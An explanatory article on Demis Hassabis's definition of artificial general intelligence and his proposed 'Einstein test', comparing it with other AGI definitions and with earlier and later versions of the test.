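# Demis Hassabis's definition of AGI and his Einstein test

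## What Hassabis said in India in February 2026

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Researchers have no agreed test for it. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, suggested one while speaking at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bengaluru. Commentators now call it the Einstein test. According to the transcript, IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026), he defined AGI as "a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities that humans can", and said that this definition "has never changed". He proposed "training an AI system with a knowledge cutoff of say 1911" and seeing whether it "could come up with general relativity", the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. He called this "a true test of whether we have a full AGI system", and thought it clear that the systems of the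 day would fail.

Hassabis was born in London in 1976 and came to AI through games. He reached master standard at chess at 13, and at 17 he co-designed *Theme Park*, a simulation game that sold several million copies. He studied memory for his doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at University College London, and in 2010 he founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Google bought the company in 2014. Its best-known systems are AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold.

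When Hassabis defined AGI in February, he was chief executive of Google DeepMind, which was trying to build it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Hassabis gave up that title on 5 August 2026 to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. In a message that appears in 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026), he wrote that he had worked towards AGI all his life and now felt it was "close at hand".

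### The terms

AlphaFold is very good at one job and useless at any other, whereas an AGI would be a single system able to do whatever a human mind can do, from proving a theorem to planning a house move. NDTV's *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums* described AGI as a hypothetical AI that reasons like a human and solves problems beyond its training data. Hassabis's test mostly concerns the ability to solve such problems.

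Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude are all built on language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and gives a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next.

Training sets those numbers, which start out random. A computer runs the network over an enormous body of text, compares each prediction with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right word more probable. After trillions of corrections, the network has learned grammar and much of the knowledge in the texts. Developers usually train it further on examples of good answers and on graded attempts at problems, so that it answers questions instead of only predicting text. When training ends, the numbers stop changing. Mathrubhumi's *Hassabis cited opportunities for AI to advance science, medicine, drug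 discovery* (2026) reported that Hassabis used the word "frozen" for this in New Delhi, the day after the Bengaluru event.

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which nothing written enters its training data, and it normally falls some months before release. Hassabis would move it back more than a century, to 1911. A model with that cutoff could read about special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time for observers in uniform motion, but not about general relativity, the theory of gravity he finished in 1915.

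Newton had treated gravity as a force that pulls bodies together across empty space. In general relativity there is no such force. Mass and energy curve space and time, and a falling body follows the straightest path that the curvature leaves open to it. The Earth goes round the Sun because the Sun's mass has curved the region through which the Earth travels. Einstein's field equations make the idea exact:

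G<sub>μν</sub> = (8πG/c⁴) T<sub>μν</sub>

The left side measures the curvature of space and time at a point. On the right, T<sub>μν</sub> stands for the energy and momentum there, G is Newton's gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. The equations predict, among other things, that light bends as it passes the Sun and that clocks run slower near a heavy body. Hassabis did not say whether a system would have to produce these equations or only the idea behind them.

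### The exchange in Bengaluru

The event took place on 17 February 2026 under the title "Transforming Discovery: AI's Role in Scientific Progress". Hassabis shared the stage with the institute's director, Govindan Rangarajan, and the moderator, Varun Mayya, who was developing a video game. They talked mostly about drug discovery, game design and advice for students, and spent only a few minutes on AGI. Mayya said that he had grown up on Isaac Asimov's fiction expecting AGI to arrive, that Gemini had at first felt like AGI to him, and that he had then raised his standard for it. He asked what capability would make Hassabis say "That's AGI!"

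Hassabis began by saying that an AGI has to match everything the human brain can do, because the brain is the only proof anyone has that general intelligence is possible. He called that quite a high bar. He said existing systems were poor at true creativity, at continuing to learn and at long-term planning. They were also inconsistent, in that a system could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still get a fairly simple problem wrong if someone phrased it in a certain way. He said a true general intelligence should not be "a jagged intelligence like that".

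Hassabis described the test last, in only a few sentences. He worded it loosely, introducing the idea with a "maybe" and the date with a "say", and he thought AI was "still a few years away" from passing. Mayya had asked for one capability, which may be why a definition about breadth ended in a test of a single feat. The choice of feat fits his earlier answer to Mayya's question about scientific taste. He described taste as a mixture of intuition and creativity, seen in asking the right question and forming one's own hypothesis. He said it was probably the hardest thing in science and probably the hardest for machines to mimic.

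Asked for his own view of AGI, Rangarajan called himself a consumer of AI and deferred to Hassabis. He added that existing tools were good enough for his students and staff to use without worrying about AGI. Mayya moved on to the commercial pressures at Google, and none of the three audience members who later asked questions returned to the test. The entire original proposal is therefore a short spoken answer, in which Hassabis did not explain how to assemble the training text or judge the result.

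In the transcript, Einstein arrives at general relativity in "1950", which is surely a mishearing of "1915", the year he presented the finished theory. IISc compiled the text "with minimal editing", and there are similar slips nearby. For example, Hassabis appears to call the brain the only "existence of proof", but he must have said "existence proof".

### Bengaluru or New Delhi?

The Bengaluru conversation was probably a separate IISc event that Hassabis attended on his way to the India AI Impact Summit, a gathering of governments, companies and researchers at the Bharat Mandapam centre in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February. Many readers, however, encountered his statement as something he had said at the summit. The conversation took place on the summit's second day, and Zaruko's *The Einstein Test* (2026), a commentary on AGI, describes it as part of the summit. There is no mention of the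 summit in IISc's transcript. In his New Delhi keynote of 19 February, which Digital Watch's *Keynote-Demis Hassabis* (2026) gives in full, Hassabis told delegates "I spent some time prior to the summit in Bangalore", and said that he had given a talk at IISc while there. The summit had opened on the 16th, so "prior" makes sense only if he meant before his own arrival.

Hassabis spoke more than once at the summit, and discussed AGI most fully in a conversation with Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the department of data science and AI at IIT Madras. AI Spectrum India places that session in the summit's research symposium, which DQIndia's *India to champion edge AI solutions with real-world impact* (2026) dates to 18 February. IANS's *AGI on the horizon, AI a huge opportunity for India's youth* (2026) also reports that he spoke that day, a Wednesday. Panda's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026)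 gives the day as Tuesday, the day of the Bengaluru event, but this is probably a day early.

In that session, Hassabis said AGI was on the horizon, "maybe in the next five to eight years". He gave the same definition as in Bengaluru and, according to Outlook Business' *We Are at a Threshold Moment*, specified that the human capabilities it refers to include creativity and long-term planning. He also listed much the same shortcomings in current systems, but explained them more fully. He said that because a model's parameters stay fixed after training, it cannot learn from experience or adapt to the person using it. It can plan over short periods, whereas people can carry out plans that take years. Asianet Newsable (2026) quoted him as saying that inconsistency was "probably one of the biggest issues", and he again called current systems "jagged intelligences".

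He also outlined a way to reach AGI. Panda reported that Hassabis expected foundation models such as Gemini, which are large models trained on very broad data, to serve as something like a model of how the world works. Developers would then add planning and reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial, error and reward. When Ravindran asked what neuroscience had taught AI, Hassabis said the brain was far more "sample-efficient" and did not need the entire internet to learn, according to *Why AI Still Cannot Match the Human Brain* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. That is somewhat relevant to his Einstein test, because everything in print by 1911 amounts to far less text than the internet.

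The keynote on the 19th was shorter and made larger claims. Hassabis now said AGI would arrive "maybe within the next five years." He compared its arrival to that of fire or electricity, and guessed that it would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and unfold ten times as fast, over a decade instead of a century. He made a similar comparison at a session for political and business leaders, according to the summary in Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary*.

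He gave two forecasts on successive days, one pointing to 2031–2034 and the other to early 2031 at the latest. The difference means little, since both were round figures he gave on stage and qualified with "maybe". By May he had settled near the early end, telling Axios (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026) that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 and now saw 2029 as a possibility.

### Did he repeat the test, and who named it?

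The Einstein test does not appear in the keynote transcript or in the accounts of his conversation with Ravindran by Outlook Business, Panda and Mathrubhumi, although all three accounts cover what he said about AGI. The reporters may have left it out, but reporters tend to keep lines like the one about Einstein and 1911.

Two newspapers nevertheless report that Hassabis proposed the test in New Delhi. Bursa's *Google DeepMind* (2026), published in Romania on 20 February, drew on the Spanish news agency EFE. It says he proposed the test at the summit, along with the five-to-eight-year forecast and the plan to combine foundation models with AlphaGo-style planning, which do both come from the session on the 18th. It also quotes him calling current tools "encyclopedic experts" that lack "a real creative dimension", but neither phrase is in the Bengaluru transcript. The quotes could come from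 an unreported part of the New Delhi session, or they could equally be Bengaluru remarks altered in translation from English into Spanish or Romanian and back.

The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), a South Korean report of 25 February, places all of Hassabis's remarks at the summit, but its quotations on AGI follow the IISc transcript almost sentence by sentence, starting with "My definition of AGI has never changed". The newspaper seems to have combined his answer in Bengaluru with his keynote in New Delhi, from which it took the comparison with the Industrial Revolution. On this evidence, Hassabis probably described the test only once that week, in Bengaluru. He may also have described it in New Delhi, but confirming that would require a full record of his session with Ravindran.

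Retellings also changed what Hassabis had said. In Bursa's retelling, the test measures a system's capacity for innovation and separates machines that reproduce information from machines that create it. Hassabis made a broader claim, that the test shows whether a system is a full AGI. The Asia Business Daily set a higher bar for AGI than he did. Its headline includes "AGI Must Surpass Human Intelligence", and its text says that AI systems should be able to surpass the brain. In Bengaluru, Hassabis had asked only that a system be capable of everything humans can do.

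Hassabis does not name the test in the transcript. The phrase "Einstein Test" was in print by 20 February, in Bursa, which did not say who had called it that. Five days later The Asia Business Daily attributed the phrase to Hassabis. Zaruko wrote more cautiously of what "is now being called" the Einstein Test. The label was not yet fixed, since gentic.news had picked up the idea from a post on X on 23 February and headlined its article *The 1911 Test* (2026). The name most likely came from a journalist or a commentator, though who used it first is unclear. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026), published in *Communications of the ACM* that May, uses the same name for a second, more detailed proposal, in which an expert committee picks the historical breakthrough, which need not be general relativity.

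## What the definition includes and whether it has changed

In Bengaluru, Hassabis defined AGI as a system that "can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities that humans can". "Exhibit" means that a system qualifies by what it can do, and nothing in the wording requires consciousness or a brain-like design. "Cognitive" leaves out the body, so a system that cannot ride a bicycle might still be an AGI. The boundary between cognitive and physical abilities is a little blurred, however. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI with people, includes motor movements among the outputs a mind produces, while *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) leaves motor skills out.

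The word "all" makes the definition demanding, and Hassabis has insisted on it. At Davos in January 2026, according to heise's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he gave the same definition and added, "And I mean all." The word "humans" is still ambiguous. It could refer to an ordinary adult or to Einstein, and how hard it is to build an AGI depends heavily on which.

### Why the brain is the standard

Hassabis explained his reasons most fully in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), an interview for the journal *Dædalus* with James Manyika, Google's president of research, labs, technology and society. He said the brain is the only existence proof of general intelligence, meaning the only real example that shows it is possible. If a physical organ can be generally intelligent, then no law of nature forbids general intelligence, and it is reasonable to try to build it.

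The example of the brain does not settle how many of its abilities a machine has to match. Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but an airliner can fly without being able to do everything a bird does, such as land on a branch. Hassabis says nobody will "really know for sure" that a system is fully general until it matches everything the brain is known to do. That is a sensible precaution with only one example to study, but a system might be general for years before anyone could be sure.

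His other argument compares the brain to a Turing machine, an imaginary device that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. The machine reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules. With the right rules, it can do any calculation a computer can, and Turing conjectured that it could carry out any step-by-step procedure. Hassabis calls the brain a biological approximation of such a machine, limited by time and memory but able in theory to learn anything computable. This would explain how minds that evolved for hunting and gathering came to build telescopes and jets. It would also mean that a computer could do whatever the brain does, provided the brain does nothing uncomputable. Hassabis told Manyika only that "maybe" most natural systems can be simulated or learned by a classical computer.

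The comparison with a Turing machine is weaker evidence about intelligence than it seems, because a cheap laptop is also an approximate Turing machine. A laptop can run any procedure it is given, but Einstein had to find his own, and Hassabis gives no argument for the step from computing to learning. He does concede one limit, the "no free lunch" theorem. Averaged over every possible problem, no learning method beats any other, so a method that does better on some problems must do worse on others. Any finite mind is therefore specialised to some degree.

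*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) turns that concession into an objection, arguing that human competence reflects adaptation to a narrow range of ecological and cultural tasks, so humans are not general in any formal sense and "human-level" is not a theoretical property. This is a serious objection for anyone who wants to prove theorems about generality. Hassabis can accept it, because he needs to assume only that the brain's range is very wide and that a machine could match it.

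### The four missing abilities

In Bengaluru, Hassabis said that AI lacked true creativity, continual learning, long-term planning and consistency. By creativity he means more than solving hard problems. He told Manyika that he wanted a system that could come up with a meaningful conjecture such as the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 statement about the distribution of prime numbers. AlphaGo found a great new strategy in Go, but he would want a system that could invent a game as elegant as Go. AI systems proved major theorems in 2026, but they were answering questions that people had already posed.

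Continual learning is more mundane. At Davos, Hassabis said that AI had a "goldfish brain" because a model can look something up on the internet but loses it by the next session. In *Dædalus* he complained that language models could not even learn a new game. Developers now work around this by having a system save notes and reread them later. This helps, but the network itself stays frozen, so it does not get better at the job as an employee does.

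Planning has improved with agents, which are models that use software tools to act over many steps. By late 2026 an agent could work on a programming task for many hours without help, but Hassabis was thinking of plans that take years.

His example of inconsistency was a system that can win Olympiad gold and still fail an easy problem. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's account of his New Delhi session, he added that experts do not fail at easier versions of problems they have mastered. An examiner who sees a student solve an Olympiad problem can safely assume that the student knows how to add fractions, but nobody can assume this of a jagged system, so its high score on a hard exam is much weaker evidence of how it would do on anything the exam left out. The same account includes the Einstein test, so he may well have repeated it in New Delhi.

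In September 2026 Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI directed by Hassabis, Manyika and Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg. According to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, the directors conceded in the launch essay that AI still failed at some basic tasks, but expected "those gaps to be closed soon". *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind, un groupe de réflexion* (2026), a French report, states that they admitted AI still lacked consistency and creativity. That admission does not mention learning or planning, but one sentence is not enough to conclude that the laboratory had solved them.

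### Which humans?

The least demanding reading of "humans" is a typical adult, and Burnell and colleagues come close to it. They propose giving the same tasks to an AI system and to a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The tasks cover ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. For each faculty, the testers would calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample. One at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in it, but Burnell and colleagues would still want further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

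A stricter reading requires an AGI to match the best living person in each field, such as the best physicist in physics and the best novelist in prose. No human has ever met that standard. Hendrycks and colleagues expressly reject it for their own definition, which covers abilities that well-educated individuals often have rather than a "superhuman aggregate" of what all of them know.

Hassabis goes further, telling Manyika that an AGI should match "the entirety of what we know that brain architecture can do". He credited that architecture with the ingenuity of history's great artists, scientists and philosophers. His standard therefore covers what people in the past could do as well as what living people can do, and it includes founding a field as well as excelling in one. At Davos he asked for a new Einstein or, in the arts, a Picasso or a Mozart.

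Few people would deny that someone who could never do physics, however good the teaching, has general intelligence. If "humans" means typical adults, an AI with the same mind could still meet the definition, because typical adults do not do physics research either. On both stricter readings the AI would fail, but so would the person, and so would Einstein, because he did not paint like Picasso.

Hassabis could reply that his standard is for a kind of brain, not for any individual. The person who cannot do physics has broadly the same brain architecture as Einstein, and a brain with that architecture produced general relativity. This is a fair reply, but it makes the comparison lopsided. Humanity gets credit for the best work of billions of brains, each with its own upbringing and training, while a candidate AGI has to do everything as one system. Some of his examples, such as jets and computers,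 also took thousands of people, with the help of libraries and factories.

It might be fairer to compare humanity with many copies of a model, each doing different work. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, suggest that AGI may arrive in roughly this form, as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. One of the three, Hassabis's interviewer and fellow director, has therefore put his name to a rather different picture of AGI from Hassabis's.

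A system that proves major theorems but cannot learn on the job fails every reading of the definition, because an ordinary office worker learns where the files are and still knows next week. A critic can therefore deny that such a system is an AGI without using the Einstein test. Of Hassabis's four missing abilities, only creativity in his sense is rare among people. Most adults learn continually, are fairly consistent and can follow a plan for years, at least when raising a child or paying off a mortgage. If developers added the other three abilities, the system might well match a typical adult, but Hassabis would still not call it an AGI.

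### "Never changed"

In Bengaluru, Hassabis told Mayya "we've always defined it and I've always defined it" in this way, going back to when he began work on AGI 20 to 30 years earlier. The claim is easier to defend for Hassabis himself than for the group he meant by "we".

His own statements from 2026 agree closely. He used almost the same words in *Dædalus*, at Davos and in both Indian cities, and his September launch essay with Legg and Manyika defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. In October, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026), which reported on a *Wall Street Journal* profile, still gave his definition as the full range of human cognitive abilities. These ten months of statements cannot confirm what he thought in 2000, but nothing in them suggests that he has changed his mind.

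The term AGI originally had a different meaning. Burnell and colleagues recount that Mark Gubrud first used it in 1997 for systems that rival or surpass the brain in complexity and speed and could do essentially any job that would otherwise need human intelligence. Legg, who did not know of Gubrud's paper, coined the term again in 2001 as a title for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. When the book appeared in 2007, it described AGI as a system with some self-understanding and self-control that could solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones, but did not require it to match everything humans can do.

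Legg's own definition was a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), notes that this leaves open "which people?". But "typically" surely means ordinary people. So DeepMind's founders had at least two definitions. The third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, later proposed a financial test for what he called artificial capable intelligence, which was whether a system given $100,000 could turn it into $1 million within several months.

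"Levels of AGI", which Legg co-wrote but Hassabis did not, describes an AGI as at least as capable as a human at *most* tasks. In it, Morris and colleagues grade systems on their performance and on the range of tasks they can handle. A "Competent AGI" performs at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. "Skilled" means that the comparison includes only people who have the relevant skill, so testers would compare a system's written English with that of literate, fluent speakers. An "Expert AGI" reaches the 90th percentile. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists two higher levels on the scale, one at the 99th percentile and a "Superhuman" level beyond every human. Morris and colleagues place Legg's definition at "Competent". Hassabis's would be near the top of the scale for performance and broader than any level on it, since he does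 not limit his definition to most tasks.

When Google (2025) announced DeepMind's paper on AGI safety in April 2025, it still described AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at "most cognitive tasks". In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues, again including Legg, wrote of a system with "all the cognitive capabilities that humans have". The September launch essay also used "all". The wording in these company documents therefore moved closer to Hassabis's within about a year.

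Legg uses more than one threshold for AGI. In the Google DeepMind podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (December 2025), he gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 and expected "full AGI" within a decade. Hassabis's definition of AGI is probably close to Legg's full AGI. If so, they disagree more about when to start using the word than about the technology.

The standards still differ even where the wording now matches. Burnell and colleagues compare AI with people who finished secondary school, and they leave creativity out of their ten faculties. They reason that a creative product has to be new and good, and that judging whether something new is good is highly subjective. They would instead measure abilities that contribute to creativity, such as switching between ways of thinking. A system could therefore come top in every faculty on Google DeepMind's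 chart before anyone had directly tested its creativity, the ability Hassabis put first in Bengaluru.

### Two rival definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Morris and colleagues like this definition's focus on performance and think economic value could serve as a measure. But they say it misses some intelligent activity that has no clear price, including much art and emotional understanding. They add that a system may be able to do a job that laws or customs bar it from doing, so a measure based on actual earnings would underrate its abilities.

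OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once tied contractual terms to the arrival of AGI, which gave the definition legal force, but it no longer does. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in a 2024 interview, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, that he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time". When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). The headline of Constantin's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) is more definite than his answer. Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term, which Hassabis had warned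 against at Davos.

Hendrycks and colleagues instead tried to turn the definition into a numerical score. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results by finding which abilities tend to go together. They adapted tests designed for people, divided them into ten areas worth 10% each, and applied them to two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

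| Area (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

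The row for long-term memory storage shows the weakness in continual learning that Hassabis complains about. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for retaining new information, and the total had more than doubled without any change in the memory score. The total can also mislead, because the areas count equally and add up. A model with no lasting memory could reach 90%, which sounds much closer to a well-educated adult than such a model would be. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, reserve the term AGI for 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several families of AGI definitions, rates this approach highly for its tested methods and for specifying precisely which human to compare against. It likewise requires parity across the whole profile to pass.

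In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, so the scores do not show how the models of late 2026 would do. Even full marks would not satisfy Hassabis, because the mathematics section ends at calculus, and most people who have mastered calculus have never proposed a conjecture that mathematicians cared about.

### A high bar or an economic one?

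The best argument for Hassabis's bar is that AI systems have repeatedly met lower ones and still turned out to lack something important. Morris and colleagues note that language models already pass some versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to seem human in conversation, and they take this as evidence that the test was too weak. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models were already AGIs because they could do so many kinds of things. Morris and colleagues replied that a model that writes code but is not reliably correct has breadth without enough performance. A system with such gaps would fail a standard that includes everything the brain can do. Hassabis would also want several clear cases of invention before he considered a system a candidate, and then an exhaustive search for flaws.

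That caution has a drawback. Much of the interest in AGI comes from its possible effects on jobs, security and the balance of power, all of which could come before a machine matches Einstein. Morris and colleagues thought that even "Competent AGI", with its median performance on most tasks, might bring rapid social change. A system could take over most office work, or be dangerous if misused, without ever having an original idea in physics. A government that waited for AGI as Hassabis defines it would probably act too late.

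An economic definition focuses on those effects, which economists can at least begin to measure, but it is a poor guide to intelligence. The work that counts as valuable changes with wages, laws and fashion, so a system could become an AGI, or stop being one, without any change in its abilities. The word "most" also allows for the failures that Hassabis calls jagged, as long as they occur in work still left to people.

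In the month Brockman announced the AGI era, Legg told the *Financial Times* that it was premature to declare AGI achieved, Constantin reported. They would have to agree on what the word meant before more sales of GPT-6 Astra or another benchmark record could settle that disagreement. The economic definition is the more useful of the two for deciding when to prepare for lost jobs or new dangers. Hassabis is right to require more than the ability to do paid work when judging whether a machine has the general intelligence that people have, but a system that learned, planned and reasoned as reliably as an ordinary adult would have a strong claim to it long before it matched Einstein.

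## Earlier and later versions of the test

Hassabis had been describing this test for at least ten months before he went to Bengaluru. The date varied between tellings, as did the theory the system had to discover. He was not the first to propose such a test.

### Where the idea came from

Hassabis was already using general relativity and Go as his examples in 2022, when an interviewer asked whether an AI system might one day earn a Nobel Prize. He replied that AI was still a tool, like Galileo's telescope, and that the credit belonged to the people who built it. He said a system would deserve the credit if it came up with something like general relativity by itself, which he compared to inventing Go rather than finding a good move in it. He did not suggest withholding modern knowledge from a system, and he remarked that it is very hard to tell exactly what was known when the great scientists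 had their ideas. This makes it difficult to set a knowledge cutoff.

The earliest clear proposal for a cutoff is *The Einstein Test*, a January 2025 preprint by David Benrimoh, Nace Mikus and Ariel Rosenfeld. It asks whether an AI given only the data available before a great insight could reproduce that insight, or something formally equivalent. Its main example is special relativity, with data that stop before Einstein published the theory in 1905. The AI would also get the results of any experiment it asked for, provided that people could have done the experiment at the time. The preprint is evidently a first version of the proposal that *Communications of the ACM* published in 2026, since the title and lead author are the same. The preprint used the name "Einstein test" a year before journalists attached it to Hassabis's version.

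Benrimoh and colleagues were looking for signs of superintelligence, meaning intelligence beyond any human's. They reasoned that a machine able to match humanity's greatest insights might surpass them. Hassabis sets much the same task but treats success as a sign of human-level intelligence.

In March 2025 Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, published *The Einstein AI model*, an essay that many readers now associate with the test. It responded to a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would compress a century of discoveries into five to ten years. Wolf had been a top student and was shocked to find himself a mediocre researcher, because he struggled to question what he had learned. He thought language models had the same weakness and expected them to become "yes-men on servers". He argued that exams would not expose this weakness, however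 hard they were, because somebody already knew the answers.

In a postscript, Wolf suggested testing a model on a recent discovery that should not be in its training data, "a modern equivalent of special relativity", to see whether it would start asking the right questions. This test uses the model's existing training cutoff, so nobody needs to train a new model on old books. But the tester has to find a suitable discovery. Wolf counted one or two paradigm shifts a year, and few of those would rank with relativity.

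Hassabis described his own version, which he called "my test", a month later in an interview with TIME (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*). He asked whether an AI with "the same amount of information that Einstein had in the 1900s" could have discovered general relativity. He did not mention training a system on old text, so at this stage the test was more of a standard than an experiment.

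That July, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, he proposed a "back test", a term traders use for testing a strategy on past prices. He would give a system "everything that was written up to 1900" and see whether it could come up with both special and general relativity.

Judging by publication date, Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld have the best claim to having first proposed a historical cutoff as a test of machine discovery. Wolf has no claim because he never suggested such a cutoff. Their claim is not very strong, however, because forecasters have long tested their methods on the past, and someone may well have proposed doing the same for scientific discovery before 2025. There is no sign that Hassabis took the idea from their preprint, and he had been using Einstein as his example for years.

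### Inventing a game as good as Go

In the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, commentators at first took its 37th move for a mistake, but it turned out to be excellent. "Move 37" became shorthand for machine creativity. Fridman asked what the Move 37 of AGI might be. Hassabis suggested the back-test, along with a system that could invent a game as deep, beautiful and elegant as Go.

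Wolf had made the same comparison in March. Move 37, he wrote, was still "essentially a straight-A student answer" to a question posed by the rules of Go, and an Einstein-level breakthrough would be more like inventing the rules. In June he told Fortune (2025) that the scientific equivalent of inventing the game is asking truly original questions. He may have picked up the comparison from Hassabis, who had used it in 2022, but anyone thinking about AlphaGo's limits could have come up with it.

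AlphaGo had a clear goal. It could play millions of games against itself, and the rules determined who won each one. Nobody has written down a rule for scoring how good a newly invented game is. Hassabis said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the systems of 2025, if told only to invent a game as good as Go, would not know how to narrow the task down to something tractable. He contrasted this with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves programs. It was good at finding incremental improvements once people had told it exactly what they wanted, such as a faster way to multiply matrices.

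An invented game would also be hard to judge. The rules of Go fit on a page, but players took centuries to find out how much followed from them. AI players could speed up part of the judging by playing a new game millions of times, which would show whether stronger players kept finding better strategies. Elegance would still be a matter of taste. A relativity test is easier to mark because physicists know the answer. For the same reason, the system's training data must stop before relativity was published, whereas any current system could try to invent a game.

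### Altman's and Ng's tests

Sam Altman suggested a test without a cutoff in September 2025, on stage in Berlin with the physicist David Deutsch. Deutsch doubted that language models were on the way to general intelligence. Altman asked whether he would change his mind if a future model, GPT-8, worked out quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen the problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him. A theory of quantum gravity would reconcile general relativity with quantum mechanics, and physicists have looked for one for most of a century.

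Altman and Hassabis both want a machine to make a major advance in fundamental physics and explain it. Hassabis said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he would expect a system to explain its workings to experts in the field. There is no accepted theory of quantum gravity, so a machine could not find the answer in its training data, but there is also no known answer to check its theory against. Experiments may not settle the question for a long time, because the effects that distinguish one theory from another are usually far too small to measure.

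The AI researcher Andrew Ng proposed a test of much more ordinary work in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), published in his newsletter at the start of that year. He complained that AGI had become "a term of hype" and that the traditional Turing test could not reliably detect it. In his "Turing-AGI Test", a judge sets several days of work for a machine or a skilled person using a computer with internet access. The judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator and then have it take calls. The machine passes if it does the job as well as the skilled person.

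A system would fail Ng's test if it could not learn on the job or made silly mistakes on the third day, and Hassabis complains of both failings. Unlike Hassabis's test, which hardly anyone in history could have passed, Ng's requires no original ideas, and many people could pass it in a trade they know.

### After Bengaluru

In February 2026 Hassabis set the test's cutoff at 1911 and its target as general relativity. In an interview that appeared in May, he instead asked whether an AI with knowledge up to 1901 could discover special relativity by 1905, according to the summary *Demis Hassabis on AGI’s Imminent Arrival and AI’s Scientific Transformation* (2026).

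In June, Hassabis discussed the test at Cannes Lions, an advertising festival. *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the test without mentioning a year and says only "relativity". The system would have the evidence Einstein had, and Albergotti thought the models at the time would probably fail. He writes that Hassabis "calls it the Einstein test", so Hassabis had apparently adopted the name by then. The article treats it as a test of creativity and does not mention AGI.

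The 1911 version reappeared in October in Kanchwala's article on the *Wall Street Journal* profile. She gives it as background, and Hassabis may not have repeated it to the newspaper.

| Version | Knowledge allowed | Theory to discover | What it tests | His AGI forecast at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, TIME | What Einstein had "in the 1900s" | General relativity | AGI | 5–10 years |
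| July 2025, Fridman's podcast | Everything written up to 1900 | Special and general relativity | One of several signs of AGI | 50% chance by 2030 |
| February 2026, Bengaluru | Up to 1911 | General relativity | Full AGI | 5–8 years |
| May 2026, interview summary | Up to 1901 | Special relativity | AGI, through a creative leap | About 2030, perhaps 2029 |
| June 2026, Semafor | The evidence Einstein had | "Relativity" | Creativity | 3–5 years |
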